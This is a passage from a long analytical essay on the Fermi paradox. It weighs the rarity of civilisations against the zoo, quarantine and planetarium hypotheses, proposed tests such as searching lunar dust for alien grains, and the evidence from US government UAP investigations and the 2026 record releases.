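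This is a serious reply to Carter, since it supplies the delay he could not think of. But the coincidence he noticed remains, now between the Sun's lifetime and the time oxygen took to build up. If oxygen usually takes much longer than that, or never builds up, civilisations are still rare, for geological reasons. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Oxygen also cannot explain the timing of the origin of life, which happened without it, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's result depends mainly on that step.

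*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two hard steps that Carter first proposed. Telescopes may eventually help show which steps, if any, are hard. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets should be rare. If the hard step is photosynthesis, many planets should have life but no oxygen. If no step is hard, oxygen and traces of technology should both be common on older planets. Finding both would make the Fermi paradox much harder to resolve, because the rarity of civilisations could no longer explain it.

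### Is Earth allowed to be special?

The absence of other civilisations seems to conflict with the Copernican principle, that we should not assume our position is special. Astronomers have repeatedly found that the Sun, the Solar System and the Galaxy are fairly ordinary. They now know of thousands of planets around other stars, though a few decades ago they did not know whether there were any. Given this record, it seems arrogant to treat life as an exception.

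But those discoveries could have gone the other way, because we might have found no planets around other stars, whereas we could never have found our own planet uninhabited. Our existence shows that intelligence is possible, but not how common it is, since a large enough universe will contain observers whether intelligence arises on one planet in a hundred or one in 10¹⁰⁰. People who accept the self-indication assumption would disagree, since they give extra weight to theories with more observers like us. Those who do not accept it can say that we may be a typical civilisation on a very untypical planet, and that a typical civilisation will find itself alone if civilisations are rare.

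Lacki identifies a weaker principle that absence does not violate, which is that whatever produced us has a nonzero chance of happening elsewhere. Even a tiny chance need not look contrived. Kipping calculates that launches of endlessly spreading probes must be rarer than about 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years to be compatible with our existence, and he calls this a fine-tuning problem. But 20 independent conditions that each have a one-in-ten chance would also give a number of that size. The Copernican principle is a good reason to doubt that the Earth is unusual in ways we have not checked, but we cannot use it to work out how many such conditions there are.

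### What absence implies about visits

If no other civilisation has ever existed within reach, then none has ever visited, every reported visit has some other explanation, and no search of the Solar System will find an alien artefact. Finding even one, however old or broken, would refute this version of the answer.

A visit from one of a few distant civilisations is possible but improbable. If ten others arose in the Galaxy during the Earth's lifetime, and each sent probes to every star within 1,000 light-years of its home, each would have covered about one part in 2,500 of a disc 100,000 light-years across. The chance that any of them reached the Sun would be about 0.4 per cent. This assumes that all ten stopped at 1,000 light-years. If just one released probes that went on copying themselves, they would probably have spread throughout the Galaxy and reached the Sun.

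The Galaxy is also unlikely to contain only a few civilisations. On the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues use, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that the number that have ever arisen in the Galaxy lies between one and a thousand. Otherwise, either practically none have arisen or thousands or more have. The origin of life is so uncertain that any particular narrow range is improbable.

Timing makes a visit in our own day much less likely still. A probe from one of the ten civilisations that flew straight past the Sun could have come at any time in the past 4.5 billion years, so the chance of a visit within the 5,000 years of written history is roughly one in 200 million. A probe that stayed could still be here, no matter when it arrived.

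## The second answer: they are here and hidden

If other civilisations are hidden, the Earth need not be a rare exception, so this answer avoids the main difficulty with absence. Life and technology could be common, and the sky could look empty because civilisations deliberately conceal themselves. The difficulty is then one of behaviour rather than biology, because these civilisations must be able to hide, want to hide, and keep hiding for as long as anyone might notice them.

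### Ball's zoo and Viewing's reserve

The radio astronomer John Ball named the idea in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere but seems not to interact with us because it has set us aside in "a wilderness area or zoo". Most people who searched for radio signals already believed that life arises wherever it can and that many places suit it. They also assumed that older civilisations want to talk to us, an assumption that Ball reversed, according to Universe Today. He predicted that we will never find such civilisations, because they do not want us to and have the technology to prevent it.

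In Viewing's version, two years later, the reserve is a region of space instead of a planet. If it covers only the Solar System, its keepers may live openly around the next star, where our telescopes might find them. A reserve extending 100 light-years in every direction would also explain why the nearby stars seem quiet, but its keepers would have to leave some 15,000 stars unused.

Ball (1985) later sorted the possible answers to Fermi's question into ten categories in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence: Where Is Everybody?* The zoo hypothesis covers two of them, in which either a few alien scientists study us discreetly or their civilisation studies us in detail but inconspicuously. In another category, which Ball called likely but very unpopular, they know about us and ignore us. In a later version of the essay, he added that aliens would not take the trouble to hide unless they were interested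 in us. He leaned towards the explanation that a few scientists are studying us, and compared us to a species of army ant that the biologist E. O. Wilson knew and cared about but Bill Clinton did not.

Ball's favourite explanation for why a civilisation would hide came from Kuiper and Morris, who argued in 1977 that full contact with a superior civilisation would cut short our development. We would only have to be taught what others already knew, and Ball did not want to be a perpetual pupil. Brin thought observers might be waiting for us to grow up, or leaving young planets fallow so that new species could mature on them. Centauri Dreams also mentions the possibility that we are in quarantine because we are dangerous.

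Drake objected that human history does not support an ethic of non-interference, and that nothing suggests we would adopt one if we were settling other stars. His objection is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the ethic inevitable, but it is weaker against the idea that a single civilisation has unusual scruples or wants to watch an undisturbed planet.

### A quarantine, a probe or a false sky

The proposals differ over what is hidden. In Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis, published in 1987, it is an entire Galactic society. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) describes the interdict as a ban on members of this "Galactic Club" contacting us or revealing themselves to us, for our sake and their own. They might lift the ban once we reached some technological, intellectual or social milestone.

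Other proposals involve much less hiding. Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that a probe might already be nearby, and in one version of the idea it stays silent until we contact it. Michael Papagiannis suggested that observers in the asteroid belt might be deciding whether to help us or destroy us. Freitas thought that visitors might not care whether we noticed them. A civilisation could send a probe out of ordinary curiosity. We are already planning to study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets, and a probe would be the natural next step if one of them looked inhabited.

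A probe might also keep quiet because it is waiting for instructions. In Barlow's plan for human exploration, a probe that finds complex life reports home and waits to be told what to do, and in one version it does nothing else in the meantime. If such a probe were here and its makers lived 50,000 light-years away, it would wait at least 100,000 years for an answer, and it might still be waiting if they had died out.

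The most extreme proposal, from Baxter's *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (2001), is that we live in an artificial universe, perhaps a virtual reality that gives us the illusion of an empty sky. Williams' *Episode 37 of Stories from Space* (2023) suggests that its purpose might be to contain us for our own good or that of other species, or to stop a young civilisation from developing so fast that it becomes a threat.

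Baxter used quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate how much energy a perfect simulation would take. A civilisation with the power output of a whole galaxy could run one of a world containing our present civilisation. No conceivable machine could do the same for a connected human culture about 100 light-years across. We would reach that size in about 500 years if we expanded in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. If the sky still looked flawless then, we could rule out a perfect planetarium.

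This test relies on Baxter's limit, which comes from physical laws that we have inferred from observation, but inside a planetarium those observations are part of the illusion. The builders might live under other laws, or have far more energy than our physics allows. The same doubt undermines the reason for proposing a planetarium. We expect other civilisations because we see billions of old stars, many with planets, but if the sky is a simulation, we do not know that any of those stars or planets exist. Ball excluded from science any category in which others interfere with us, because we could no longer trust our experiments, but he added that calling a hypothesis unscientific is very different from calling it wrong.

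### What hiding requires

Except in the planetarium hypothesis, a hidden civilisation must meet four requirements to explain both the undisturbed Earth and the empty sky, and the requirements must hold for very different lengths of time.

| Requirement | How long it must hold |
|---|---|
| Someone reaches the Earth, or lays claim to it, before settlers do | Once, perhaps billions of years ago |
| Nobody settles the Earth or contaminates it | Up to 4.5 billion years |
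| No signal or artefact gives the others away | A few centuries, since we built telescopes |
| Newcomers stay out or accept the rule | As long as new civilisations keep arising |

A lone probe needs only to go unnoticed, but then something else must explain why nobody settled here.

Arriving early is the easiest requirement to meet. De Magalhães (2015) points out in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* that the Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for more than two billion years. Anyone in the Galaxy with good enough telescopes has therefore had time to notice and come. But the same signs would also attract explorers with no interest in keeping the Earth as a reserve. A civilisation that wanted a reserve would have to arrive before them or be strong enough to remove them.

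Keeping the Earth unused is much harder. Brin, in *Xenology*, observes that a visiting starship could have changed the whole history of life here without landing colonists, if its crew had merely been careless with their rubbish or sewage. If the protection had a 1 per cent chance of failing in any million years, an excellent record by human standards, its chance of lasting two billion years would be about two in a billion. For even odds of lasting that long, the risk of failure would have to be about one in 3,000 per million years.

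The selection effect weakens this objection, because we could have evolved only in a reserve where protection held. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, concludes that the zoo hypothesis is justifiable only on such grounds. But the selection effect does not explain why the keepers remain hidden, because we could also exist on a planet whose keepers had shown themselves.

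Concealment may not have had to last long. Amri Wandel has argued that if extraterrestrial civilisations are interested mainly in technological societies, they would need to enforce non-interference for only a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. His proposal makes the third requirement much easier to meet, but not the second, because somebody or something must still have kept settlers away during the billions of years before there was technology here.

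Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, quoted in Centauri Dreams, say that a crowded Galaxy's many inhabited planets, industrial waste heat and drifting debris would be difficult to hide. The science fiction writer James Cambias goes further, arguing in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) that a zoo's inmates cannot remain unaware of other civilisations, because they will detect their keepers. Keepers who lived further away would be harder to see, but they would need more energy to reach us and so would give off more heat and light.

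Cambias is right that there is a trade-off, but "impossible" is too strong. Our searches would have missed most kinds of civilisation even if none were trying to hide, so the keepers have not yet needed much skill, though they will need more as our instruments improve. Guarding one planetary system also does not obviously require an enormous civilisation nearby, since a few machines powered by local sunlight might be enough.

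The defenders of a reserve would also have to deal with newcomers. Cambias points out that a reserve needs a clear boundary, and that firing lasers or fast projectiles at approaching ships is a clumsy way to mark one. An expanding civilisation might fire back. Barlow thinks the defenders would have the advantage, because a probe arriving at 0.01*c* has to slow down, which makes it visible and leaves it little fuel to resist with. At that speed, a one-tonne probe must shed about as much energy as a one-megaton bomb releases, and defenders already spread through the Solar System could plausibly see that happen. A probe that flew past without braking would be harder to catch, but it could also do less.

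### One civilisation that sets the rule

The universality objection is most severe here, because secrecy is easier to break than a shared policy of staying at home. One civilisation could end it with a single message, without crossing the Galaxy to settle the Earth. A zoo that relies on voluntary restraint by thousands of civilisations is a very "soft" explanation, Ćirković's term for one that needs many separate causes. Crawford regards the zoo hypothesis as the most plausible way for the Galaxy to be crowded, but he doubts that it can work with many civilisations, because he sees no reason for them all to follow the same rules.

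The usual reply is that one civilisation may control the others, so they don't decide independently whether to hide. Bracewell called the first civilisation to gain such control a pre-emptive civilisation. Barlow works out when one could exist, using the average time *T* between new civilisations and the time *L* for which each civilisation, or its probes, stays active.

His probes explore the Galaxy in about ten million years. If *T* is longer than that, a civilisation can usually finish exploring before the next one appears, and if *L* is at least as long as *T*, it will typically still be active when it does. It would then know of every newcomer and could control its growth. If *T* is ten million years or more, at most about 1,000 civilisations have appeared in the Galaxy's ten-billion-year history. A single controller is therefore more plausible in a thinly populated Galaxy than in the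 one Ball imagined, where intelligent life is almost everywhere.

In a busier Galaxy, several long-lived civilisations would expand into one another. Barlow considers three outcomes:

- Their probes mingle freely. We should then see many in the Solar System, he argues, and we do not.
- They agree on borders, so that each star lies in one civilisation's zone.
- They go to war. Each side would turn all the material it could reach into probes, and Barlow takes the unmined Solar System and the survival of star-forming clouds as signs that no all-out war has happened.

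He prefers the idea that civilisations have borders to the idea that they mingle. Earth would then lie in one civilisation's zone, and only that civilisation would have to want a zoo. His case against mingling is weak, since we have searched so little of the Solar System that we could easily have missed many probes. But if borders exist, fewer decisions have to go the same way.

Even if one civilisation controlled the region around us, keeping us unaware of others would not depend on it alone. It could stop probes at the border, but not radio waves or waste heat, so neighbours outside would also have to stay quiet or be too faint for us to detect. The controlling civilisation would also have to maintain the same policy throughout its territory. Messages take up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, and over such distances a single founding culture could divide into thousands. Machines that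 cannot change their instructions would enforce the policy more reliably than a living society, but the longer they ran and the more often they copied themselves, the more chances there would be for errors in those instructions.

### Could a common policy hold?

In 2011, Thomas Hair proposed a way for civilisations to come to share the same customs without force. If the first civilisation had the Galaxy to itself for a long time, up to 300 million years in his model, it could meet each new civilisation as it emerged and pass on its customs, including a rule against contact. The newcomers would follow these customs because they would have grown up with no others.

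Forgan objected that a long head start in time is not enough, because the civilisations are also far apart. He calculated, for each civilisation and the next one to arise,

*H* = *c*²(Δ*t*)² − *d*²

where Δ*t* is the time between their first radio telescopes and *d* is the distance between them. If *H* is positive, a signal from the older can arrive before the younger is able to receive it, so the younger grows up under its influence. If *H* is negative, the younger develops customs of its own first. Two civilisations that arise 10,000 years apart and 30,000 light-years from each other fail this test, however eager the older one is to teach.

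Forgan placed up to 10,000 civilisations at random around a ring of the Galaxy that includes the Sun. *H* switched repeatedly between positive and negative, breaking the chain of influence each time. The chain also broke in more realistic simulations based on the history and structure of the Galaxy. Even when civilisations were rare, with gaps of up to 300 million years between them, every one of the 30 runs contained at least one break.

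This test is stricter than necessary because it compares each civilisation only with the next. A newcomer that the previous civilisation could not reach might still hear from a much older one. Forgan's second study allows for this by sorting civilisations into groups. The first civilisation leads a group, and each later one joins if the leader's signals reach it in time and the two overlap. The remaining civilisations form new groups in the same way. A Galactic Club exists if all civilisations end up in one group.

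With 500 civilisations, a single group formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average, even under the most favourable timing. When they lasted only 100,000 years and arose over a span of hundreds of millions of years, nearly every civilisation was alone, because the earlier ones had died out before the later ones arose. Forgan concludes that a Club can form only if all civilisations last much longer than a million years and arise quite close together in time. Otherwise the Galaxy contains several "cliques", and a clique that bans contact with us cannot enforce the ban on the others.

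Forgan also concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilisation would not be enough to unite the Galaxy. This is hard to reconcile with his own rule, because his inhabited zone is about 65,000 light-years across. A first civilisation that arose more than 65,000 years before any other and never died out would therefore reach all of them in time, and every one would join its group. He bases his conclusion on runs in which lifetimes varied widely around a low average, so the longest-lived civilisation need not be the first. The models are good evidence against a tradition passed from one short-lived culture to another, but they do not test Barlow's controller, which is both first and lasting.

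Forgan also makes an assumption that favours the zoo hypothesis. He counts a civilisation as a member of the Club if it has merely heard from the leader, even though people often hear of a rule and ignore it. He allows that cliques might agree on a common policy after they meet, but thinks they would bring very different views of rights and duties to the discussion. If the zoo hypothesis is true and depends on uniformity, he thinks somebody has most likely imposed it by political or military means. On his account, the hypothesis therefore depends more on a dominant power than on a shared ethic, and nobody knows how often such powers arise or how long they last.

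### Which versions can we test?

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu divide the zoo hypothesis into a testable and an untestable version. In the testable version, nobody is trying to hide, and we have failed to notice a small probe because space is large. In the untestable version, an advanced civilisation conceals itself on purpose. They compare this version to a faith because we can credit the civilisation with whatever powers it needs to escape detection. They accept that it could be true but call it a distraction from scientific work.

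Perfect concealment would indeed produce exactly the same observations as an empty Galaxy. But imperfect concealment, whether deliberate or not, could leave evidence for us to find, because a civilisation may try to hide and fail, or be unable to hide everything. Most versions of the hypothesis also include claims about the rest of the Galaxy that we could discover to be false.

| Version | What would support it | What would count against it |
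|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of the whole Galaxy | An offer of contact when we pass some threshold | An ordinary signal from any other civilisation |
| Quarantine of our region | Signs of others everywhere except nearby | Open activity around nearby stars |
| Quiet probe | Finding the probe | A thorough search of the Solar System |
| Perfect planetarium | A flaw in the sky | A human culture 100 light-years across that finds no flaw |

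Of these observations, only the search for probes is within reach, and it has barely begun. Crawford suggests that future telescopes might provide another hint. Planets with rich biospheres would be difficult to disguise, and a planet like the Earth could produce technological species many times in a billion years. If such planets turned out to be common and none showed any trace of technology, we might suspect that somebody was hiding it, or equally that a great filter lies between complex life and technology. Crawford expects that we may need to send our own interstellar probes to find out which.

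### Asking them to answer

A cheaper approach is to address the observers directly. Allen Tough set up a website that invited any extraterrestrials watching us to get in touch, such as by email. De Magalhães objected that they might have no means of connecting to a computer on Earth. Spacecraft have picked up radio and television signals leaking from Earth, so he proposed broadcasting the invitation on ordinary stations.

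The message would acknowledge the zoo hypothesis, say that we want to talk, ask for help with the dangers our civilisation faces, and suggest replying on the same frequencies. Many stations would broadcast it regularly, preferably at ultra-high frequencies rather than on AM radio, which the upper atmosphere normally traps. De Magalhães argues that this carries little of the risk people see in beaming messages to other stars, since the broadcasts would be no more conspicuous than those we already make, and anyone watching already knows where we are.

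De Magalhães expects no reply and thinks that we are probably not being watched. Silence could mean that nobody is listening, that observers missed the message, or that they chose to ignore it, so it would be very weak evidence against the zoo hypothesis. If hidden observers had one chance in a thousand of answering, silence would reduce the odds that they exist by only 0.1 per cent. Observers who have waited for millions of years seem unlikely to change their policy because of a television broadcast. But a reply would show that they exist, and the attempt costs almost nothing. De Magalhães adds that an explicit request for help would change our moral position. If we later learned that observers had received it and done nothing, we would be entitled to an explanation.

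### Dust that a quarantine could not stop

In the 1990s the radio astronomer Alexey Arkhipov suggested a test that does not depend on the keepers' cooperation. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, and *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019) gives his estimate that between 3 and 15 per cent of it ends up between the stars. Starlight pushes out the smallest specks, and giant planets can fling out larger pieces. Crawford argues that even a civilisation that had kept the Earth in quarantine for an astronomically long time might be unable to stop such particles from drifting into the Solar System. Grains of some unusual alloy could then be lying in the Moon's soil.

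The Moon is a good place to look because it has collected dust for about four billion years, with no weather or living things to destroy it. That long record would also help us detect keepers who began to hide only when we developed technology, because most of the dust would have landed long before then and they would have to sift the Moon to remove it.

*Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, by Lewis Pinault, Crawford and colleagues, describes how small grains could travel between the stars. Interstellar gas slows them and wears them away, but heat-resistant grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius could survive for 100 million to a billion years and travel thousands of light-years. The Sun's light and magnetic field turn many of them back. Any that reach the Moon hit it at 2.4 kilometres per second or more, because it has no air to slow them. A small fraction would arrive slowly enough to survive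 whole or in part. Researchers would use image-recognition software to find unusual grains and then examine them in the laboratory.

Finding nothing in a cubic metre of lunar soil would exclude a Galaxy in which Sun-like stars shed, on average, more than about a tenth of the Earth's mass in durable artificial dust. That is roughly the mass of Mars, and some 250 times the mass of our asteroid belt. The search could therefore test for civilisations that take planets apart to build enormous structures, which later grind themselves to dust, but we would learn almost nothing from it about civilisations that run a few thousand spacecraft. If only one Sun-like star in ten ever had a civilisation, each civilisation would have had to shed about an entire Earth mass to reach the same average. If the limit tightens in proportion to the volume searched, 250 cubic metres would lower it to one asteroid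 belt per star.

Pinault and colleagues consider grain-sized devices sent here deliberately to sense or record their surroundings. They estimate that the chance of detecting them may be orders of magnitude higher than for dust that was not sent deliberately. Under a quarantine, the most likely sender would be whoever enforces it, and they might consider a cloud of tiny sensors less conspicuous than a single large probe.

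Drifting dust would be evidence about the number of civilisations, not about whether they hide. A single grain undoubtedly made by aliens would refute the claim that no other civilisation has ever existed, even if its makers died out a billion years ago and never knew of the Sun. Someone who accepts Crawford and Schulze-Makuch's choice between rarity and a zoo would take many such grains, from many different sources, as strong support for the zoo. A sample with no such grains would be evidence against a Galaxy full of heavy industry, and would count equally whether or not its civilisations were hiding from us.

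### Visits without landings

If others or their machines are hiding in the Solar System, they probably arrived long ago. Keepers who protected the Earth from settlers must have been here, or close by, before the settlers could come. Even observers who care only about technology cannot have travelled far since they noticed ours. Our broadcasts have been leaking into space for about a century. A ship that set out when it received them could have arrived by now only from within about nine light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, or 50 light-years at nearly the speed of light. Unless the observers lived that close, they or their machines were already stationed nearby.

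Extraterrestrials could study Earth without landing or even entering the atmosphere, because humans broadcast their news and entertainment into space. A machine a few metres across could do this from the asteroid belt. Civilisations enforcing a quarantine might do so from outside the Solar System, without ever having entered it.

Hidden visitors should produce no sightings as long as the hiding works, so the lack of any confirmed sighting is no argument against them. The zoo hypothesis can explain a reported sighting only as a lapse in the hiding or a change of policy. Ball thought that some alien scientists were probably studying us, but that UFOs had nothing to do with them.

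## Reported sightings as evidence of visits

Reported sightings are the main reason many people think that visitors are here, although visitors who hid successfully would leave us nothing to see. One correct report of an alien craft would end the Fermi paradox, because it would make premise 6, that we know of no one who has come, false. Hart set the UFO hypothesis aside because few astronomers believed it. This is weak support for the fact on which his whole case depends, because the astronomers' opinion is only as reliable as their knowledge of the reports. Hart cited no study of the reports, although there were several. The US Air Force had collected 12,618 reports between 1947 and 1969, and a University of Colorado team had reviewed the subject in 1968 at the Air Force's request.

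### What would count as evidence

American officials now call UFOs unidentified anomalous phenomena, or UAP. According to NASA's *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena Independent Study Team Report* (2023), scientists should start by assuming that a UAP has a known natural or technological cause, unless the evidence rules that out. Even an honest witness's account cannot do this alone, because nobody can repeat the observation or check it for misjudged distances and speeds. A record from several calibrated instruments might rule out known causes if it showed an object moving or accelerating in ways that no known aircraft, drone or balloon can.

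A record of a sighting must include the object's distance, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. In the "GoFast" video, which a US Navy jet recorded with an infrared camera, a small object seems to skim the sea at great speed. A NASA team used the camera angle, range and jet's altitude shown on the screen to calculate that the object was at 13,000 feet. The jet's own motion, at about 435 miles an hour, made the object appear to race across the water far below. The object moved about 390 metres in 22 seconds, an average of 40 miles an hour, which is a typical wind speed at that height. It was also colder than the sea, so there was no sign of heat from an engine. The speed is approximate because the team neglected the effect of wind on the jet, but the object was most likely drifting.

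Proof of an extraordinary acceleration would still not be proof of extraterrestrials. NASA says that extraterrestrial life must be "the hypothesis of last resort", after every other explanation has failed. Crawford illustrates the danger of this rule with a passage from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which astronomers treat every signal as natural unless it is clearly artificial. The more natural explanations they devise, the harder it becomes to recognise a real message. Crawford agrees that we should keep this danger in mind but doubts that it explains the paradox, because many alien activities would be obviously artificial and some civilisations might want us to notice them.

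A piece of an alien craft would be much better evidence than a video, since laboratories anywhere could test it. Another approach is to look for craft on their way here. The NASA team points out that any alien object in our atmosphere must first have crossed the Solar System, where asteroid surveys might detect it by its unusual speed or path.

### Eighty years of investigations

The *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024), by the US military's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), reviewed about two dozen official investigations of UAP since 1945. None confirmed that any sighting was of extraterrestrial technology, and all concluded that most sightings were of ordinary things that people had misidentified. The longest investigation, the Air Force's Project Blue Book, left 701 of its 12,618 cases unidentified, or about one in eighteen. A statistical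 study for the Air Force, completed in 1954, found that every case with enough data could be readily explained.

Some investigators were open to the extraterrestrial explanation. According to a single unconfirmed account, the staff of an Air Force project concluded in 1948 that UFOs were "interplanetary", and the Air Force's chief of staff rejected their report for lack of proof. From 2009 to 2012, the Defense Intelligence Agency paid a contractor that later proposed a publicity campaign based on the assumption that "E.T. visitations are true". AARO found that the agency's programme had reviewed many old cases and interviewed witnesses, but AARO could find no other substantial casework.

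AARO also interviewed about 30 people, many of whom believed that the government was hiding alien craft. None had worked on the secret programmes they described. One said that a former officer had told him about touching an extraterrestrial spacecraft. The officer denied it, but remembered once touching an F-117 stealth fighter. AARO tested a piece of metal that supposedly came from a crashed alien craft and found that it was an ordinary manufactured alloy, mostly magnesium, zinc and bismuth.

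In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Shellenberger (2024) relayed critics' complaints that AARO's review was full of factual errors and poor references. The review does contain careless passages. For example, it lists four military air accidents in New Mexico in July 1947, then says two sentences later that the military reported none there that month. Such mistakes are a good reason to check the review's historical account against the original records, but they do not provide the confirmed case that AARO failed to find.

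### The recent case counts

AARO also publishes an annual count of new reports. The latest, the *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, came out in July 2026 and covers the year to 30 May 2025. The table compares its figures with the previous year's, as reported by Brown (2026) in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*.

| Outcome | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
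|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 49 | 114 |
| Awaiting approval for closure | 243 | 3 |
| Archived for lack of data | 444 | 191 |
| Remainder | 21 | 11 |
| **All reports** | **757** | **319** |

The remaining 2025 reports are nine that merited further analysis and two that AARO merged with other reports of the same event. AARO also resolved 256 older cases during the year, bringing the total resolved to 370. It attributed all of them to ordinary things, including balloons, birds, drones, aircraft, satellites, one rocket launch and one person flying a jet pack.

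These counts are a poor guide to how often strange things happen, because they depend on who is looking and who is willing to report. In the 17 years before March 2021, the US military received 263 reports. In the next 18 months, after it began encouraging pilots to report sightings, it received 247. The yearly rate rose more than tenfold, which NASA attributes partly to a weaker stigma and partly to greater awareness that UAP might endanger aircraft or be foreign surveillance. AARO says its reports come disproportionately from the United States and from places where American forces operate, because the military's sensors are there.

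### Why cases stay unresolved

In both years AARO archived about 60 per cent of the new reports. It archives a case when there is too little data to tell whether the object behaved like something ordinary or outperformed all known technology, and it can reopen the case if better data turn up. We can therefore infer little about an object from the fact that its case is unresolved.

Sightings often seem mysterious because of the instruments that recorded them. NASA notes that most of these instruments were designed for other purposes and that crucial details, such as the sensor's settings and exact position, are often missing. Many military recordings are secret because they would reveal what American sensors can do, regardless of what the images show, and this secrecy makes them seem more mysterious. Some apparent UAP turned out to be faults in the recording. In a drone video from South Asia,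 an object seemed to leave a wake in the air, but AARO judged that the object was probably a commercial aircraft and the wake an effect of video compression.

People's estimates of altitude are also unreliable. Civilian pilots often told AARO that a light was at 45,000 to 60,000 feet (about 14 to 18 kilometres), but many of these lights were sunlight flashing off satellites hundreds of kilometres up. During the year, AARO began using a three-dimensional modelling tool, with which it identified 238 reported UAP as satellite flashes. More than half of these must have been older cases, because AARO resolved only 114 of the year's new cases by any method.

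In its historical review, AARO concluded that better data would reveal ordinary explanations for most of the unsolved cases too. That is likely, but the resolved cases are weaker support for it than they seem. All 370 cases resolved in fiscal 2025 had ordinary explanations, partly because AARO resolves a case by matching it to something known. A real alien craft would remain unresolved unless the evidence was good enough to prove what it was. The resolved cases are therefore not a random sample of all reports. If they were, the rule of three would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one report in 120 was of something extraordinary.

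An unresolved case is not much evidence for visitors either. Suppose AARO archives 60 per cent of reports of ordinary objects as unresolved, and would archive every report of an alien craft. Learning that a report was archived then multiplies the odds that it was of an alien craft by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Odds of one in a million would rise to less than two in a million.

The more interesting cases are those that AARO has enough data to pursue or cannot easily dismiss. Several reports from near military sites and other critical infrastructure described objects that seemed to outperform any known technology, but included no technical data. Two reports described electronic interference with an aircraft, and AARO has not decided whether a UAP caused it. AARO is also still investigating a Navy report of about 100 objects in the air off Virginia and two probably uncrewed craft on the water. The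 craft on the water suggest but do not prove a human operator.

### The files released in 2026

On 8 May 2026 the US government began publishing its UAP records on a public website. The first release contained more than 160 records, according to OPB's *UFO files spanning decades are released by Defense Department* (2026), and President Trump invited people to decide for themselves what was going on. Further releases followed on 22 May, 12 June, 10 July and 7 August.

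The sixth batch, released on 18 September, included papers from a secretive military programme that had studied aerospace threats, according to CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026). The seventh, on 23 October, contained an AARO memorandum about a matte-black triangular object that two federal agents said they had seen near a secure facility. A third official supported their account, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of War Publishes Seventh Batch of UAP Records* (2026). The eighth came on 20 November. *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (Richardson, 2026) describes a video of a UAP near a Navy vessel in the Middle East and a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings, 250 of them that July.

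These releases give outsiders more to examine, but releasing a record does not make it better evidence. As Brown points out, the website mixes photographs and videos with digital reconstructions, which show what somebody described rather than what a camera recorded. Three officials who agree about a black triangle make a stronger case than one, since it is less likely that all three invented it. They could still have all misidentified the same distant object, and nobody can work out its size or speed without a measured distance.

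### What "no verifiable evidence" means

In March 2024 AARO's acting director, Tim Phillips, announced that the office had found, in the Department of War's published wording, "no verifiable evidence that any UAP sighting has represented extraterrestrial activity". His successor, Jon Kosloski, repeated the finding to the Senate that November. The finding does not rule out visits by alien craft, because a real craft could have left only an unverifiable report. It also has no bearing on whether there is a silent probe in the asteroid belt, since AARO's reports come from pilots and military sensors near the Earth.

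AARO's failure to find proof of alien visits is evidence mainly against visits that would probably have left some. Suppose that all 701 of Blue Book's unidentified cases were alien craft, and that each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving proof, such as a fragment or a clear record from several instruments. The chance that none left any would be less than one in a thousand. If each had only a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving proof, the chance that none did would be about 50 per cent. The lack of proof is therefore strong evidence against hundreds of careless visits, but weak evidence against a handful of visits or against visitors who almost never leave a trace.

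### Crawford's three reasons

Crawford accepts that there would be no paradox if UAP were alien craft. He rejects the idea for three reasons:

- Nothing logically connects UAP with extraterrestrial technology, although enthusiasts assume a connection from the start.
- There is no persuasive evidence that UAP are the work of extraterrestrials.
- If they were, the Galaxy would have to contain a great many technological civilisations, and there is no other evidence that it does.

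The fact that a sighting is unidentified gives us no reason to pick extraterrestrials from the long list of possible causes. In its historical review, AARO warns that the term "UAP" wrongly suggests that the sightings have a common nature. Balloons, birds, planets, rocket plumes and sensor faults are grouped under it only because somebody once failed to identify them.

But extraterrestrials do belong on that list. NASA sees an "intellectual continuum" from technology around other stars, through probes in the Solar System, to alien machines in our own atmosphere, and argues that anyone who finds one of these plausible should find all of them at least plausible. Crawford wants a search for alien artefacts in the Solar System, so he can hardly rule out one entering the atmosphere. Still, a machine in our skies is less plausible than a dead probe on an asteroid, because the probe can lie there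 unnoticed for a hundred million years, while the machine has to escape being seen clearly by billions of people and their cameras.

Crawford's point about evidence is the strongest of the three, and the official record supports it. Most of the unresolved cases lack the data needed to confirm or refute an extraterrestrial explanation, so they don't help settle whether extraterrestrials have visited. Crawford still thinks scientists should study UAP, since we may learn something new from unexplained phenomena.

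His argument about a crowded Galaxy works for visitors who came because they noticed our technology, but not for all visitors. Our broadcasts are so recent that those who noticed them must have come from within about 50 light-years, where there are roughly 1,900 stars. If we should expect one of those stars to have a civilisation, and civilisations are spread evenly among the stars, the Galaxy must have about 50 million civilisations.

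The argument also applies to visitors who first happened to arrive after modern sightings began in 1947. Hart thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if anyone had first come within the last 5,000 years, and a first arrival within the last 80 would be a much greater one. Such an arrival would be likely only if new visitors came very often.

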